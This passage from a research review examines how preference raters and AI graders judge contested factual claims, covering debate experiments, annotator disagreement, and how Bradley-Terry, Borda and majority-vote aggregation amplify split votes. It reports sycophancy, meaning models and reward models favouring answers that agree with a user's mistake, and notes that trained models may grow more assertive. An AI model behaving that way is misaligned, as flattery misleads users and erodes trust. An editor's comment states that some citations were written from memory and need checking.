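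That overall change is small because large changes in opposite directions largely cancelled out. The table divides the single-adviser sessions by whether the person and the adviser were each right.

| Person's first answer | Adviser argued for | Sessions | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | The right answer | 135 | 89.6% |
| Right | The wrong answer | 140 | 49.3% |
| Wrong | The right answer | 83 | 74.7% |
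| Wrong | The wrong answer | 90 | 18.9% |

A mistaken adviser talked people out of a correct answer about half the time. When the adviser argued for a mistake people had already made, about four in five kept their wrong answer. Something similar could easily happen in preference data, because two answers to the same prompt often come from the same model and may contain the same mistake. If a rater already believes that mistake, neither answer will contradict it.

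Debate improved accuracy by about 7 percentage points among both mainstream and sceptical participants. Its advantage over a single adviser was 15 points for mainstream participants. For sceptics, the advantage was under 5 points and not statistically significant, partly because they also improved with a single adviser.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used a newer debater, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and 507 people. The questions covered scientific and technical subjects that few people know well, and about half the participants started with a false general belief about their topic, for example that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser made no significant difference.

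The gain is large, but people were choosing between two options, so their final accuracy was only modestly better than guessing. The debate group also happened to start about 10 points below the single-adviser group, which left it more room to improve.

Combining several people's judgements worked better. When Carro and colleagues grouped participants and weighted their votes by confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting participants discuss the debate with each other did not improve accuracy further. Confidence helped identify correct judgements, since 74% of those rated at least 75 out of 100 for confidence were correct, compared with 61.3% of all judgements.

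This seems to conflict with Soprano's finding that more confident workers made larger errors. The difference may be because Carro and colleagues' participants had just read both sides. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, too, confidence matched accuracy better after a debate than after a single adviser, although people who were more than 80% sure were overconfident in both cases. A developer who wants to give confident raters more weight should probably first check that those raters have seen the best case against their answer.

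AI judges did not benefit reliably from debate. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after it read debates, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the drop was not quite statistically significant. When Carro and colleagues put a false belief about the topic into Claude Sonnet 4's instructions, it got 13.1% of the questions right before the debate and 8.1% after. Newer models may do better, but an AI grader whose written policy contains a factual error could well stick to that error regardless of the answers it is grading.

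### When the rater only picks the better answer

Preference raters seldom see a debate, and many are not required to look for evidence. Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024) report in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* that human raters agreed with subject experts about 70% of the time, and AI graders did so about 64% of the time. These figures are not specific to contested claims, where raters might do worse.

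In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking and colleagues generated answers that varied in assertiveness and complexity, and found that people preferred the more assertive ones. Assertiveness also distorted people's judgements when they were specifically marking errors, so raters can miss a factual mistake in a confident answer even when they are looking for one. People's overall preference scores reflected many kinds of error but gave too little weight to factual errors and inconsistency.

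A developer who suspects that raters are rewarding tone therefore cannot just ask similar raters to mark errors separately. Hosking and colleagues suggest using trained annotators with incentives to be accurate, or carefully combining several annotators' judgements. Resnick and colleagues' results suggest that requiring each rater to find a source could also help. Hosking and colleagues found preliminary evidence that training on preference scores makes a model more assertive. If so, each round of training could make the model's errors sound more confident, and the next raters could miss more of them.

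Hedging seems to lower an answer's ratings. In 2024 Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues examined preference datasets used to train language models and reported that people were biased against answers expressing uncertainty. When experts disagree, this bias penalises the more accurate answer. For example, an answer on saturated fat that explains why the trials conflict has to express some doubt, so raters may prefer one that says butter is harmless.

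Raters also reward agreement. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In existing preference data, they found that people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes ranked a convincingly written answer that agreed with a user's mistake above a correct one.

In the standard set-up that Lambert describes, the rater talks with the model herself, so the user's views may well be her own. If so, Sharma and colleagues' result is the closest evidence that raters judge contested claims by their own beliefs when nobody has asked them about truth. If the rater is judging someone else's conversation, she might prefer a response that agrees with the user for another reason, such as thinking it rude to contradict a customer.

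These studies from 2023 and 2024 used the models and data of that time. Today's models write differently, so the size of each effect may have changed. The weakness persisted in 2025, when participants in a study by Rahman and colleagues gave up correct answers about half the time after a fluent adviser argued against those answers.

### Three routes to a vote on the minimum wage

Suppose three raters compare two answers about a $15 minimum wage. Answer A includes an official estimate of job losses, and answer B is that it depends on one's point of view. The first rater sees a factual question and picks the answer she believes. The second sees a matter of opinion and picks B because it leaves room for both sides. The third can't tell what kind of question it is and picks the answer that sounds more confident.

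This account is inferred from separate findings, and nobody seems to have followed raters through all the steps. The best-supported route is through raters' existing beliefs. La Barbera and colleagues found that people judging truth favoured claims that fitted their views, and Sharma and colleagues found a similar pattern in preference votes. These beliefs need not lead to a bad vote, because a rater who recognises that a question is factual may look for evidence and change her mind.

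Surveys show that many people class disputed factual claims as opinions, but it is a guess that they then reward a balanced answer. The debate experiments don't test this, because participants had to choose one side. Resnick and colleagues' raters could say that they didn't have enough information to judge an article, and they did so less than 3% of the time, but they knew that the question was about truth rather than opinion.

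Hosking and colleagues found that people prefer assertive answers in general, but did not show that this preference is stronger in raters who can't tell which answer is true. Rahman and colleagues' data offer some indirect support for that idea. In the single-adviser sessions, people who started with the right answer but low confidence abandoned it 40.7% of the time, compared with 26.7% for those who started with strong confidence. They had read an argument, though, so something other than its tone may have swayed them.

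It is also hard to say whether A or B sounds surer. A gives a definite figure, but with a range that runs from close to zero to much higher. B shows no doubt because it makes no claim about jobs. C has the most to gain from this third kind of rater, because it states flatly that the rise would eliminate no jobs and leaves out the evidence that it might.

A developer could partly tell apart the reasons behind raters' votes by rewriting A to make the opposite claim in the same tone and showing the new pair to similar raters. If belief drives the votes, raters who think the rise would lead to job losses should switch from A to B, and those who think the opposite should switch from B to A. Raters who want balance should still pick B, and raters who follow tone should choose as before. Raters who vote by belief and raters who have checked the evidence would both respond to the change, so distinguishing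 them requires claims on which the rater's belief and the evidence disagree.

<!-- Note to editor: Zhou et al. and Sharma et al. were not among the pages supplied for this section. What the text says about them comes from general knowledge and needs checking before publication. The page for Hosking et al. held only the conclusion. The figures requested for all three are therefore missing, as are 2025–2026 follow-ups on assertiveness, hedging and agreement with the user. -->

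## What annotator disagreement can and cannot show

Raters who judge the same pair of answers often pick different ones. They may disagree about the facts or about what makes an answer good, or one of them may have clicked the wrong button. Researchers used to treat nearly all disagreement as error, but many now treat it as information. For contested claims, researchers cannot tell from votes alone whether a dissenting rater has different beliefs or tastes.

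### From error to information

Researchers who train software on human labels have traditionally assumed that each example has one correct label. They judged the quality of their data by inter-annotator agreement, so they took disagreement to mean that the task was badly defined or that the annotators needed more training. Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, rejected this assumption after asking people what medical sentences said about two highlighted terms. Everyone agreed about a sentence that called antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus. People disagreed about a sentence saying that DDT was used in the Second World War, when antibiotics were in short supply, to control the insects that spread typhus. This sentence implies that antibiotics treat typhus but doesn't quite state it. The disagreement reflected that vagueness, which a single label would have hidden.

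Medical experts did no better overall than the crowd at labeling the relations that sentences stated, partly because the experts' medical knowledge influenced their reading. One sentence mentioned a physician who had identified "the relationship" between haemophilia and a joint disease. The experts labeled it as saying that one causes the other, which they knew to be true, while the crowd read it more literally and marked no relation. Raters' beliefs seem to influence their preference votes in a similar way.

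Aroyo and Welty also argue that truth outside mathematics is relative and closely tied to consensus. This is plausible for the meaning of a vague sentence, since meaning depends on how people use words, but much less plausible for whether antibiotics cure typhus.

When only a few people label each example, it is hard to tell a real difference of view from carelessness. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski collected enough labels to check in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (2019). For each of about 500 sentence pairs, 50 people used a slider to rate how likely the second sentence was if the first was true. If people had shared one view and made random slips, their ratings would have clustered around a single point. The ratings for most pairs did, but about 20% of pairs had a substantial second cluster, and the extra clusters generally helped predict ratings the researchers had held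 back. People were divided, for example, over whether swatting something has to be forceful.

The variance of the ratings rose as people saw more context, from 0.34 with single words to 0.41 with whole sentences and 0.56 with a paragraph, although longer texts are also more tiring to judge. A second cluster of ratings is good evidence that a disagreement is not random, but it doesn't explain it. For example, two clusters for an answer about crime could come from people who like bluntness and people who like tact, or from people who have seen the crime figures and people who haven't.

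In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021), Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues advise researchers to decide in advance how to treat disagreement between annotators. In descriptive annotation, researchers ask for annotators' own views and keep the differences. In prescriptive annotation, they write one view into the guidelines and ask everyone to apply it. To show the contrast, Röttger and colleagues had three groups of 20 people label the same 200 tweets as hateful or not. The last column of the table gives Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance.

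| What the group received | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| A question about whether they personally felt the tweet was hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| A question about whether it met the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| The same question about criteria, with only a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The short definition did no better than asking for personal feelings, so a line or two about truthfulness in a rater's instructions may not do much. Detailed guidelines clearly got people to apply the same rule, but that does not make the rule correct. Raters could agree just as often if their guidelines included the false claim that violent crime rose in 2025.

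Neither descriptive nor prescriptive annotation handles contested empirical claims well. Röttger and colleagues say that people can hold "diverse valid beliefs" about the right label. That is reasonable for beliefs about what counts as hateful, but conflicting beliefs about last year's murder rate cannot all be valid. A descriptive dataset would keep a mistaken belief as another perspective, and a prescriptive one would require somebody to look up the rate first. Röttger and colleagues warn that researchers using descriptive data cannot easily tell a difference of view from an annotator's error.

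Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026) reviewed annotation research published between 2020 and 2025. They argue that common practices still treat human disagreement as technical noise, which they call the "consensus trap".

### Ten reasons for a split vote

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied disagreement in two preference datasets. In MultiPref, four raters compared the two answers in each of about 10,000 pairs. HelpSteer2 had about 12,000 pairs, and three to five raters scored each answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues treated the difference between a rater's two scores as that rater's preference.

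A pair counts as diverging if raters disagreed about which answer was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. By this definition, raters diverged on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Some raters significantly preferred one answer while others significantly preferred the other on 11% of all pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2.

Zhang and colleagues then read samples of the diverging pairs and sorted them by apparent cause. They could assign several causes to a pair, so each column of the table adds up to about 160%.

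| Apparent cause | What raters seemed to disagree about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | Which of several valid readings of the prompt to answer | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Whether to use lists, headings or paragraphs | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Which piece of creative writing was better | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | How much expertise to assume | 10% | 10% |
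| Safety | How to handle a possibly harmful request | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | Whether to attempt a task or say it can't be done | 4% | 4% |
| Comply or refuse | Whether to do what the user asked | 5% | 4% |
| Refuse or refuse | Which way of declining was better | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Whether an answer had a mistake, or how much it mattered | 14% | 24% |

The paper attributes most disagreement to raters' individual tastes and much less to rater error. This seems right for prompts such as whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. However, its list of causes has no category for raters' different beliefs about the world.

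### Where a difference of belief would have been filed

"Errors" is the closest category, since it covers invented facts and other mistakes that some raters overlook or don't mind. It works well when the person sorting the pairs can see that an answer is wrong, as with a false step in a calculation. For a contested claim, that person would first have to decide which raters were right.

Suppose raters split between a long answer that estimates job losses from a higher minimum wage and a short one that says there would be none. A researcher who would rather not judge the economics could reasonably categorize the disagreement under "verbosity". If she thought the user might have been asking whether the policy was a good idea, she could categorize it under "underspecified task" instead.

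One of Zhang and colleagues' examples may be a case like this. A user asked why Latinos are privileged. One answer said that Latinos, like all people, can experience both privilege and oppression, while the other corrected the user, saying that they are not privileged. Zhang and colleagues classed the raters' disagreement as one about two kinds of refusal. But "privileged" combines a factual comparison, such as of income and treatment by employers, with a judgement about what is fair. A rater's choice could easily have depended on what she believed about the comparison.

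The lack of a category for contested factual beliefs in Zhang and colleagues' list does not show that such cases are common. They developed the list from 100 diverging pairs in each dataset, and most of the prompts were ordinary requests. If 1% of diverging pairs involved a contested factual belief, a random sample of 100 would contain none of them about 37% of the time. They also worked from existing judgements and did not question the raters, so they could have missed a difference of belief even in the pairs they examined. Three of them sorted the same pairs independently and agreed only moderately, with a kappa of just under 0.6 for both datasets.

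### Firm scores from divided raters

Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models score two answers almost as far apart when raters are divided as when they agree. One model, trained on the combined HelpSteer2 scores, put the two answers 1.57 points apart on average when raters agreed on a winner and 0.86 points apart when most called it a tie. The gap was 1.22 when raters diverged and 1.34 when they diverged strongly. Models trained with the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a rater prefers one answer, had the same problem. Training on every individual vote instead of the majority vote did not solve it.

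On MultiPref, an AI grader named a winner about as often when the raters diverged (73.8% of pairs) as when they agreed (73.1%).

As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues trained reward models to predict both an average score for each answer and how widely raters' scores would spread around it. They then tested how well models could distinguish pairs of answers that strongly divided raters from pairs on which raters agreed. Given one pair of each kind, guessing would identify the divided pair half the time. The standard Bradley–Terry model identified it 46% of the time on MultiPref and 48% on HelpSteer2, compared with 62% and 58% for the best model that predicted a spread. A third kind of model, which predicted how many raters would give each score from 1 to 5, reached 65% on HelpSteer2. Predicting the spread did not make the model worse at picking the answer raters preferred.

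These gains are modest, and the predicted spread does not show what the raters disagree about. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers could remove divisive examples from training and general tests, or handle them specially. That is sensible when the answers differ mainly in length. But if raters are divided because many of them are wrong about the crime trend, developers would be removing a question on which the model's accuracy particularly needs checking.

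### Why votes cannot separate beliefs from values

A simple model of a rater shows why it is so hard to recover her reasons. Suppose she scores each answer like this and picks the one with the higher score:

score = (weight on truth × belief that the answer is true) + (weight on tone × liking for its tone).

The prompt again asks how a $15 minimum wage would affect jobs, but the two answers are new. Answer A says bluntly that at least 500,000 jobs would be lost. Answer B says, more warmly, that fewer than a million would be. Both are true if the loss is 700,000, so the probabilities a rater assigns to the two answers can add up to more than 1. All three raters score A's tone at 0.2 and B's at 0.6.

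| | Weight on truth | Weight on tone | Belief in A | Belief in B | Score for A | Score for B | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.44 | A |
| Rater 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.36 | 0.68 | B |
| Rater 3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.54 | B |

A's score for rater 1, for example, is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.60. The developer sees identical votes for B from raters 2 and 3, but rater 2 chose B because she thinks it is more likely to be true, while rater 3 thinks A is more likely to be true and chose B because she cares more about tone.

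The majority vote is also misleading here. B wins by two votes to one, although two of the three raters think A is more likely to be true. A developer who took the vote as a judgment about the facts would wrongly conclude that most raters think B is more likely to be true.

Many other combinations of beliefs and weights would produce a vote for B. If the two weights add up to 1, anyone with rater 3's beliefs picks B as long as her weight on truth is below about 0.57. Asking how strongly each rater prefers B would not reveal which combination she holds either. Rater 2 prefers B by 0.32 and rater 3 by 0.19, but someone with rater 3's beliefs and a weight on truth of about 0.11 would also prefer it by 0.32.

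A developer could ask each rater how likely she thinks it is that at least 500,000 jobs would be lost, and how likely that fewer than a million would be. Rater 2 would answer 0.4 and 0.7, and rater 3 would answer 0.7 and 0.4. To learn how much weight each rater gives to tone, the developer could ask whether she would change her vote if the answers swapped tones. Rater 2 would stay with B, while rater 3 would switch to A. Asking which tone the raters like would not reveal these differences, because they like the same one.

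New evidence might change rater 2's vote without changing rater 3's. Suppose a convincing study raised both raters' belief in A to 0.9 and lowered their belief in B to 0.2. Rater 2 would switch to A, scoring A at 0.76 and B at 0.28. Rater 3 would still choose B, scoring B at 0.48 and A at 0.41. Better information would therefore correct rater 2's vote, but a developer who wanted rater 3 to choose A would have to make A friendlier.

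Real raters are more complicated than this. Tone can affect what they believe. Hosking and colleagues found that assertive wording made people worse at marking errors. A rater may also not know how much weight she gives to different qualities, or may overstate how much truth matters to her.

### Asking people why they chose

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, asked people directly about their reasons. Their 1,500 participants, from 75 countries, held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. The researchers encouraged participants to spend some of these on their own values or on topics that people around them disagreed about. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

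Before the conversations in PRISM, participants said how important it was for a model to be factual and informative. After each conversation, they rated how factual and informative their favourite opening answer had been, and how much this had influenced their choice. These two ratings correspond roughly to belief and weight on truth in the formula, which makes PRISM unusually useful for this problem.

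On average, participants rated factuality 79 out of 100 as a reason for their choice, compared with 67 for reflecting their own values or culture. But people who rated an answer as factual also tended to say that this was why they chose it, and neither rating was closely related to what they had said in the earlier survey. Perhaps people who liked an answer gave it high marks for everything. If so, the two ratings do not separately measure whether people believed an answer was factual and how much factuality mattered to their choice.

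PRISM has other gaps for this purpose. Participants rated the factuality of only their favourite answer, so a rating of 70 doesn't show whether they thought a rejected answer deserved 40 or 90. The wording also combined "factual" with "informative", though an answer can be informative in some respects and still contain false claims. The survey had no question about whether participants thought a disputed claim had a factual answer.

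### Raters who disagree with themselves

Comparing one rater with another is less useful if neither has settled preferences. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for cases where the same person had scored identical or very similar material more than once. In PRISM, the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 20% of these cases. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful prompts are, the figure was 36%. One PRISM participant scored the same exchange of greetings at 10, 50 and 100. Another scored the same neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model at both 87 and 54.

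Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which a PRISM participant had given the same exchange clearly different scores. They judged that the participant had no real preference in 25 cases and had formed one on the spot in 14. In four, the measurement had failed, for example because the participant had not read carefully. Only one case seemed to involve a genuine preference that had not yet settled. These shares apply only to inconsistent scores, so they don't show what proportion of all preference ratings is meaningless.

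Their categories, like Zhang and colleagues', leave out factual belief. A rater who looked up the crime figures between two sessions and changed her score would count as inconsistent, although her second score would be better informed. A rater firmly convinced of something false could be perfectly consistent. Checking for consistency is still a good way to find careless or arbitrary ratings, but a developer who keeps only the most consistent raters may keep some of the most stubborn. Removing inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is not yet known whether such filtering improves reward models.

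Inconsistency also makes it harder to work out a rater's weights from a long series of votes. A developer could try to measure how much she cares about tone using pairs that make the same claims in different tones, then adjust for it when interpreting her votes on contested claims. This works only if she cares about tone about equally across topics and days.

### More than one acceptable answer

Some disagreement may exist only because raters have to choose. Two people who think both answers are fine can still vote differently. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) avoided forcing a choice by having 20 Malaysians mark each of three answers to a prompt as acceptable or not. Three people judged each prompt. For 85 of the 107 prompts, or 79%, at least two answers each had majority approval.

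The 79% figure is close to what random acceptance would produce. Participants accepted 65% of all the answers, and if they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more answers with majority approval. The study therefore shows that people will often accept several answers when the form allows it, but not that they agreed about which answers were acceptable.

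Chua and colleagues illustrate their argument with the date of Malaysia's independence. It could be 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaya joined with other territories to form Malaysia. A rater may accept both dates because the question could refer to either event, not because she thinks history is a matter of opinion. If the question named the Federation of Malaya, she could reject 1963. So accepting two answers, or saying that both sides of a disagreement could be right, does not show that a rater sees the question as one of values.

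### The missing study

No study seems to have asked preference raters directly whether each of a set of contested claims was a matter of fact, of opinion or of both, and then compared their answers with their votes. Some research on disagreement comes close. Zhang and colleagues had raters' votes but inferred the reasons behind them. Kirk and colleagues asked raters for their reasons, but didn't ask whether they saw the claims as matters of fact or opinion.

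*Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (October 2026) uses something like the right labels. Annotators received a question with two answers, already divided into claims, and up to ten pieces of possible evidence for each claim. They labeled each claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information, or as "Unevaluable" if it was not the kind of statement that can be true or false.

Unlike Pew's "borderline" label, these labels separate claims that lack evidence from claims that have no correct answer. For example, the guidelines class a claim that someone called Ohtani was born at 21:03 on a particular day as lacking enough information, not as unevaluable. However, the labels show how people classify claims when they are given definitions and evidence. A preference rater may have neither, and may not classify the claim at all.

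Raters' written reasons may also show whether a preference rests on facts or values. The raters for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) ranked answers by strength of preference, could check facts with a search engine, and had to explain each ranking in a sentence or two. A researcher could read the explanations for pairs that involve contested claims. One rater might write that answer B's figure was more accurate, and another that B was friendlier. Many explanations would probably be less clear. A rater who wrote that B was "more balanced" might mean that the evidence is mixed, or that it would be rude to tell people they are wrong, and the researcher would have to ask her which.

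## How split votes become a reward score

To train a reward model, a developer has to turn raters' disagreements into scores. The standard formulas use only the share of raters who chose each answer, so they treat a split over facts the same way as a split over taste.

### From 60% of the votes to 98% of the answers

Suppose many raters compare the first two answers about a $15 minimum wage. Sixty percent prefer answer A, which gives the official estimate of job losses. The other 40% prefer answer B, which says it depends on one's point of view.

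For this pair, the Bradley–Terry formula is:

probability of preferring A = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap)), where gap = A's score − B's score.

A gap of zero gives 50%. Training searches for the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. With enough votes on this pair, those are the scores that predict 60%, so

gap = ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41.

The developer then trains the language model to earn high scores, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, derive the best possible result of this training for two answers. It amounts to

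new odds of A over B = old odds × e^(gap/β),

where β is the strength of the penalty, usually between 0.01 and 0.1. At β = 0.1, the multiplier is 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58. A model that started out equally likely to give either answer would give A about 98% of the time.

This small gap has such an effect because the penalty is even smaller. If the model always gave A, its average score would rise by half the gap, about 0.20, while the penalty would be only 0.1 × ln 2, or about 0.07. At β = 1, the penalty for always giving A would exceed the gain, and the model would settle at giving A 60% of the time, which matches the raters' split.

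Some developers collect several votes on each pair and keep only the majority choice. If five raters vote independently and each has a 60% chance of choosing A, at least three choose it 68% of the time. Over many such panels, about 68% of the labels used to train the reward model favour A.

| What the reward model learns from | Support for A | Score gap | A's share after training, β = 1 | A's share after training, β = 0.1 |
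|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every vote | 60% | 0.41 | 60% | 98.3% |
| The majority of each five votes | 68% | 0.77 | 68% | 99.95% |

The result also depends on the starting model. If it gave A only 1% of the time, the multiplier of 58 would raise that to about 37%, while A would reach only 1.5% at β = 1. An answer that the starting model never gives stays at zero however much raters like it. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) call the extreme form of this "preference collapse", in which a lopsided starting model makes the trained one discard minority opinions entirely. They observed it in experiments with two small language models.

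All these figures assume ideal conditions: unlimited votes, a reward model that can score this pair without affecting any other, only two possible answers, and training that reaches its optimum. In practice, developers may stop training early or rescale the scores, which changes what a given β means. The gap could also be larger than 0.41, since Zhang and colleagues found that real reward models scored the two answers in a pair nearly as far apart when annotators disagreed as when they agreed.

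### What a third answer changes

A third answer, C, says flatly that the rise would cost no jobs. The 60% who prefer A rank B second and C last because they think C is false. The other 40% rank B first because it takes no side, and C above A because they doubt that the rise would cost jobs. A beats both B and C by 60 to 40, and everyone prefers B to C.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that in such a case, with unlimited data and no restrictions on the scores, Bradley–Terry training ranks answers by their average share of the vote against the others. This is the Borda rule, a voting method from the eighteenth century. A averages 60%, B averages 70% (40% against A and 100% against C), and C averages 20%.

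B therefore gets the highest score, although most raters prefer A to B. Fitting the formula to these votes puts B's score about 0.31 above A's. At β = 0.1, a model that started out equally likely to give any of the three answers would end up giving B about 95% of the time. When there was no C, the same votes on A and B from the same raters made A the near-certain answer.

Halpern and colleagues note that the Borda rule favours broadly acceptable answers over ones that some people love and others hate. That can be useful when a group is choosing a restaurant. On a contested empirical claim, though, it helps an answer that takes no position, as long as raters on each side prefer it to the other side's claim.

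Majority labels would put A narrowly first here. If five raters vote on each pair and the developer keeps only the winner, A's average rises to about 68% and B's falls to 66%. With very large panels, this method ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win, and A wins both of its contests. Using majority labels exaggerated A's lead over B in the first example, but in this one it keeps A from ranking below B.

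The ranking also depends on which answers the developer compares. Suppose the language model produces four versions of A that differ only in wording, raters are indifferent between them, and each pair gets equal weight. Each version of A now averages 54%, and B averages 52%, because B faces A more often and C less. A leads again, although no rater has changed their mind. This problem arises in practice because language models often paraphrase themselves. Halpern and colleagues (2025) describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours. It requires a measure of closeness, so somebody has to decide whether "about 1.3 million jobs" and "over a million jobs" are the same answer.

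Another approach, Nash learning from human feedback, doesn't give each answer a single score. It looks for the model whose answers do best in head-to-head votes against any rival model's answers. With the three answers here and no penalty for moving away from the starting model, it would always give A, since A beats both of the others. If the majority instead preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A, it would give each answer some of the time.

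If the 60% were wrong about jobs, a method that faithfully followed the majority would faithfully reproduce the error.

### When a majority is evidence of the truth

Slocum and colleagues use an example about values to argue against amplification. In an imagined survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, 55% of people choose a higher minimum wage, and the rest choose job training, a universal basic income or lower taxes on the rich. A model that nearly always gave the majority's choice would misrepresent the public. They propose splitting the penalty into two parts, one that keeps the model close to its starting point and one that preserves variety in its answers. At one setting, the model's answers match the raters' split if the starting model gives each answer equal odds.

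Matching the split is a poor aim for an empirical question. If 60% of raters are right about whether violent crime fell in 2025, a model that matched them would be wrong 40% of the time. Amplifying the majority would be much better, as long as the majority is right. Slocum and colleagues acknowledge that amplification has a similar benefit when raters disagree because of random error. In the Anthropic dataset they used, raters disagreed 37% of the time, and researchers think much of that disagreement was noise.

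The Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 shows when a majority vote can be trusted. It assumes that voters choose between two options, one of which is correct, and that each voter has the same chance of being right, independently of the others. If that chance is above one half, the majority is more likely to be right in larger groups, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows, but below one half, larger groups do worse.

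| Chance that each rater is right | Majority of 5 is right | Majority of 101 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 68% | 98% |
| 40% | 32% | 2% |

The developer got the same 68% by reducing five votes to one label. The increase from 60% was a gain in accuracy if the raters were judging truth and made independent mistakes, but it only exaggerated how popular a tone was if they were choosing the one they liked.

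The theorem needs a correct answer that does not depend on the vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* notes that philosophers disagree about whether moral questions have such answers, and that judgements of taste may have none. It adds that the question in a political vote is often unclear. People choosing a president may be judging who would best serve the public good or who would best satisfy citizens' preferences. The question "Which answer is better?" is at least as unclear for annotators.

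Raters' errors may not be independent even if the raters never talk to each other. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) imagine a government asking economists in late 2007 whether a recession is coming, and preventing them from conferring. The economists' errors will still tend to coincide if they all read the same misleading data on banks' balance sheets or make the same mistaken assumption about financial markets. Even weather that gives them all a headache could cause shared errors. Similarly, raters who check a claim about crime against the same news story will tend to make the same errors.

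Suppose the easily available evidence is sound for 70% of questions and misleading for the other 30%. Each rater is right 75% of the time on the first group and 25% of the time on the second, which averages to 60%. A majority of 101 raters will be right on nearly all of the first group and wrong on nearly all of the second, so its accuracy is about 70%, and adding another thousand raters would not raise it. If each rater instead had an independent 60% chance of being right on every question, the majority would be right about 98% of the time.

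*Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula for what correlated votes are worth:

effective number of voters = n / (1 + (n − 1)γ),

where n is the number of voters and γ is the correlation between any two of them. In the example, γ is about 0.22, so the 101 raters are worth between four and five independent ones. No panel with that correlation could be worth as many as five.

Partisanship can have the same effect as a misleading source. Suppose raters are right 80% of the time when the truth suits their party and 40% when it does not. In an evenly divided panel of 101, the errors largely cancel and the majority is right about 99% of the time. If 81 of the raters belong to one party, the majority is right only about a third of the time when the truth does not suit that party. Recruiting equal numbers from each party helps with this kind of error, but not with mistakes that both parties make.

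AI graders may be especially likely to make the same mistakes, because developers train them on similar text in similar ways. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested a panel of AI graders on 1,000 items with known labels. It estimated what kinds of mistake each grader made, then simulated how accurate the majority would be if the graders made those mistakes independently. The simulation accounted for some items being harder for every grader, so if the real panel was still less accurate than the simulated one, the gap came from other dependence between graders. The paper found that the nine graders' votes were equivalent to about two independent votes, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44 by the formula above.

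*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) separates cases where all the graders fail together from cases where only a vulnerable subgroup does. The second kind is easier to fix because a developer can discount the subgroup. But measuring either kind requires questions with trusted answers, and for contested claims somebody has to check those answers first.

### Estimating who is reliable

A developer might want to give better raters' votes more weight. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate each person's error rate without knowing the right answers. The paper dealt with patients' records, where people may record the same fact about a patient differently.

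The method alternates between estimating how accurate each rater is and how likely each answer is to be correct. It can start by treating the majority's answer to each question as provisionally correct and counting how often each rater gives that answer, which produces a first estimate of her accuracy. It then calculates how likely each answer is to be correct, giving more weight to the raters who seem more accurate. It uses these probabilities to update the accuracy estimates, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change. The full version estimates a separate error rate for each kind of mistake, so it can identify a rater who often misses false claims but rarely objects to true ones.

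This method works well when there is a right answer and most raters have some idea of it. If four raters usually agree about what the crime statistics show and a fifth clicks at random, the method will detect that the fifth rater's votes carry no information and give them no weight.

A method that assumes one answer in each pair is correct gives badly misleading results on value questions. Suppose five raters compare many pairs, each containing a blunt answer and a tactful one, both accurate. Three raters choose the blunt answer 80% of the time, and the other two choose the tactful answer 80% of the time. Starting from the majority, the method labels the blunt answer correct and estimates that the first three raters are right 80% of the time and the other two 20% of the time.

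If someone is right only 20% of the time on a two-way choice, her votes are still useful, because the opposite answer is right 80% of the time. The method therefore counts the two tactful raters' votes as evidence against the answers they chose. When the panel splits three to two in favour of bluntness, each of the five votes multiplies the odds for the blunt answer by four. If the odds started even, they end at 1,024 to 1, a probability of 99.9%, even though the raters disagreed only about manners.

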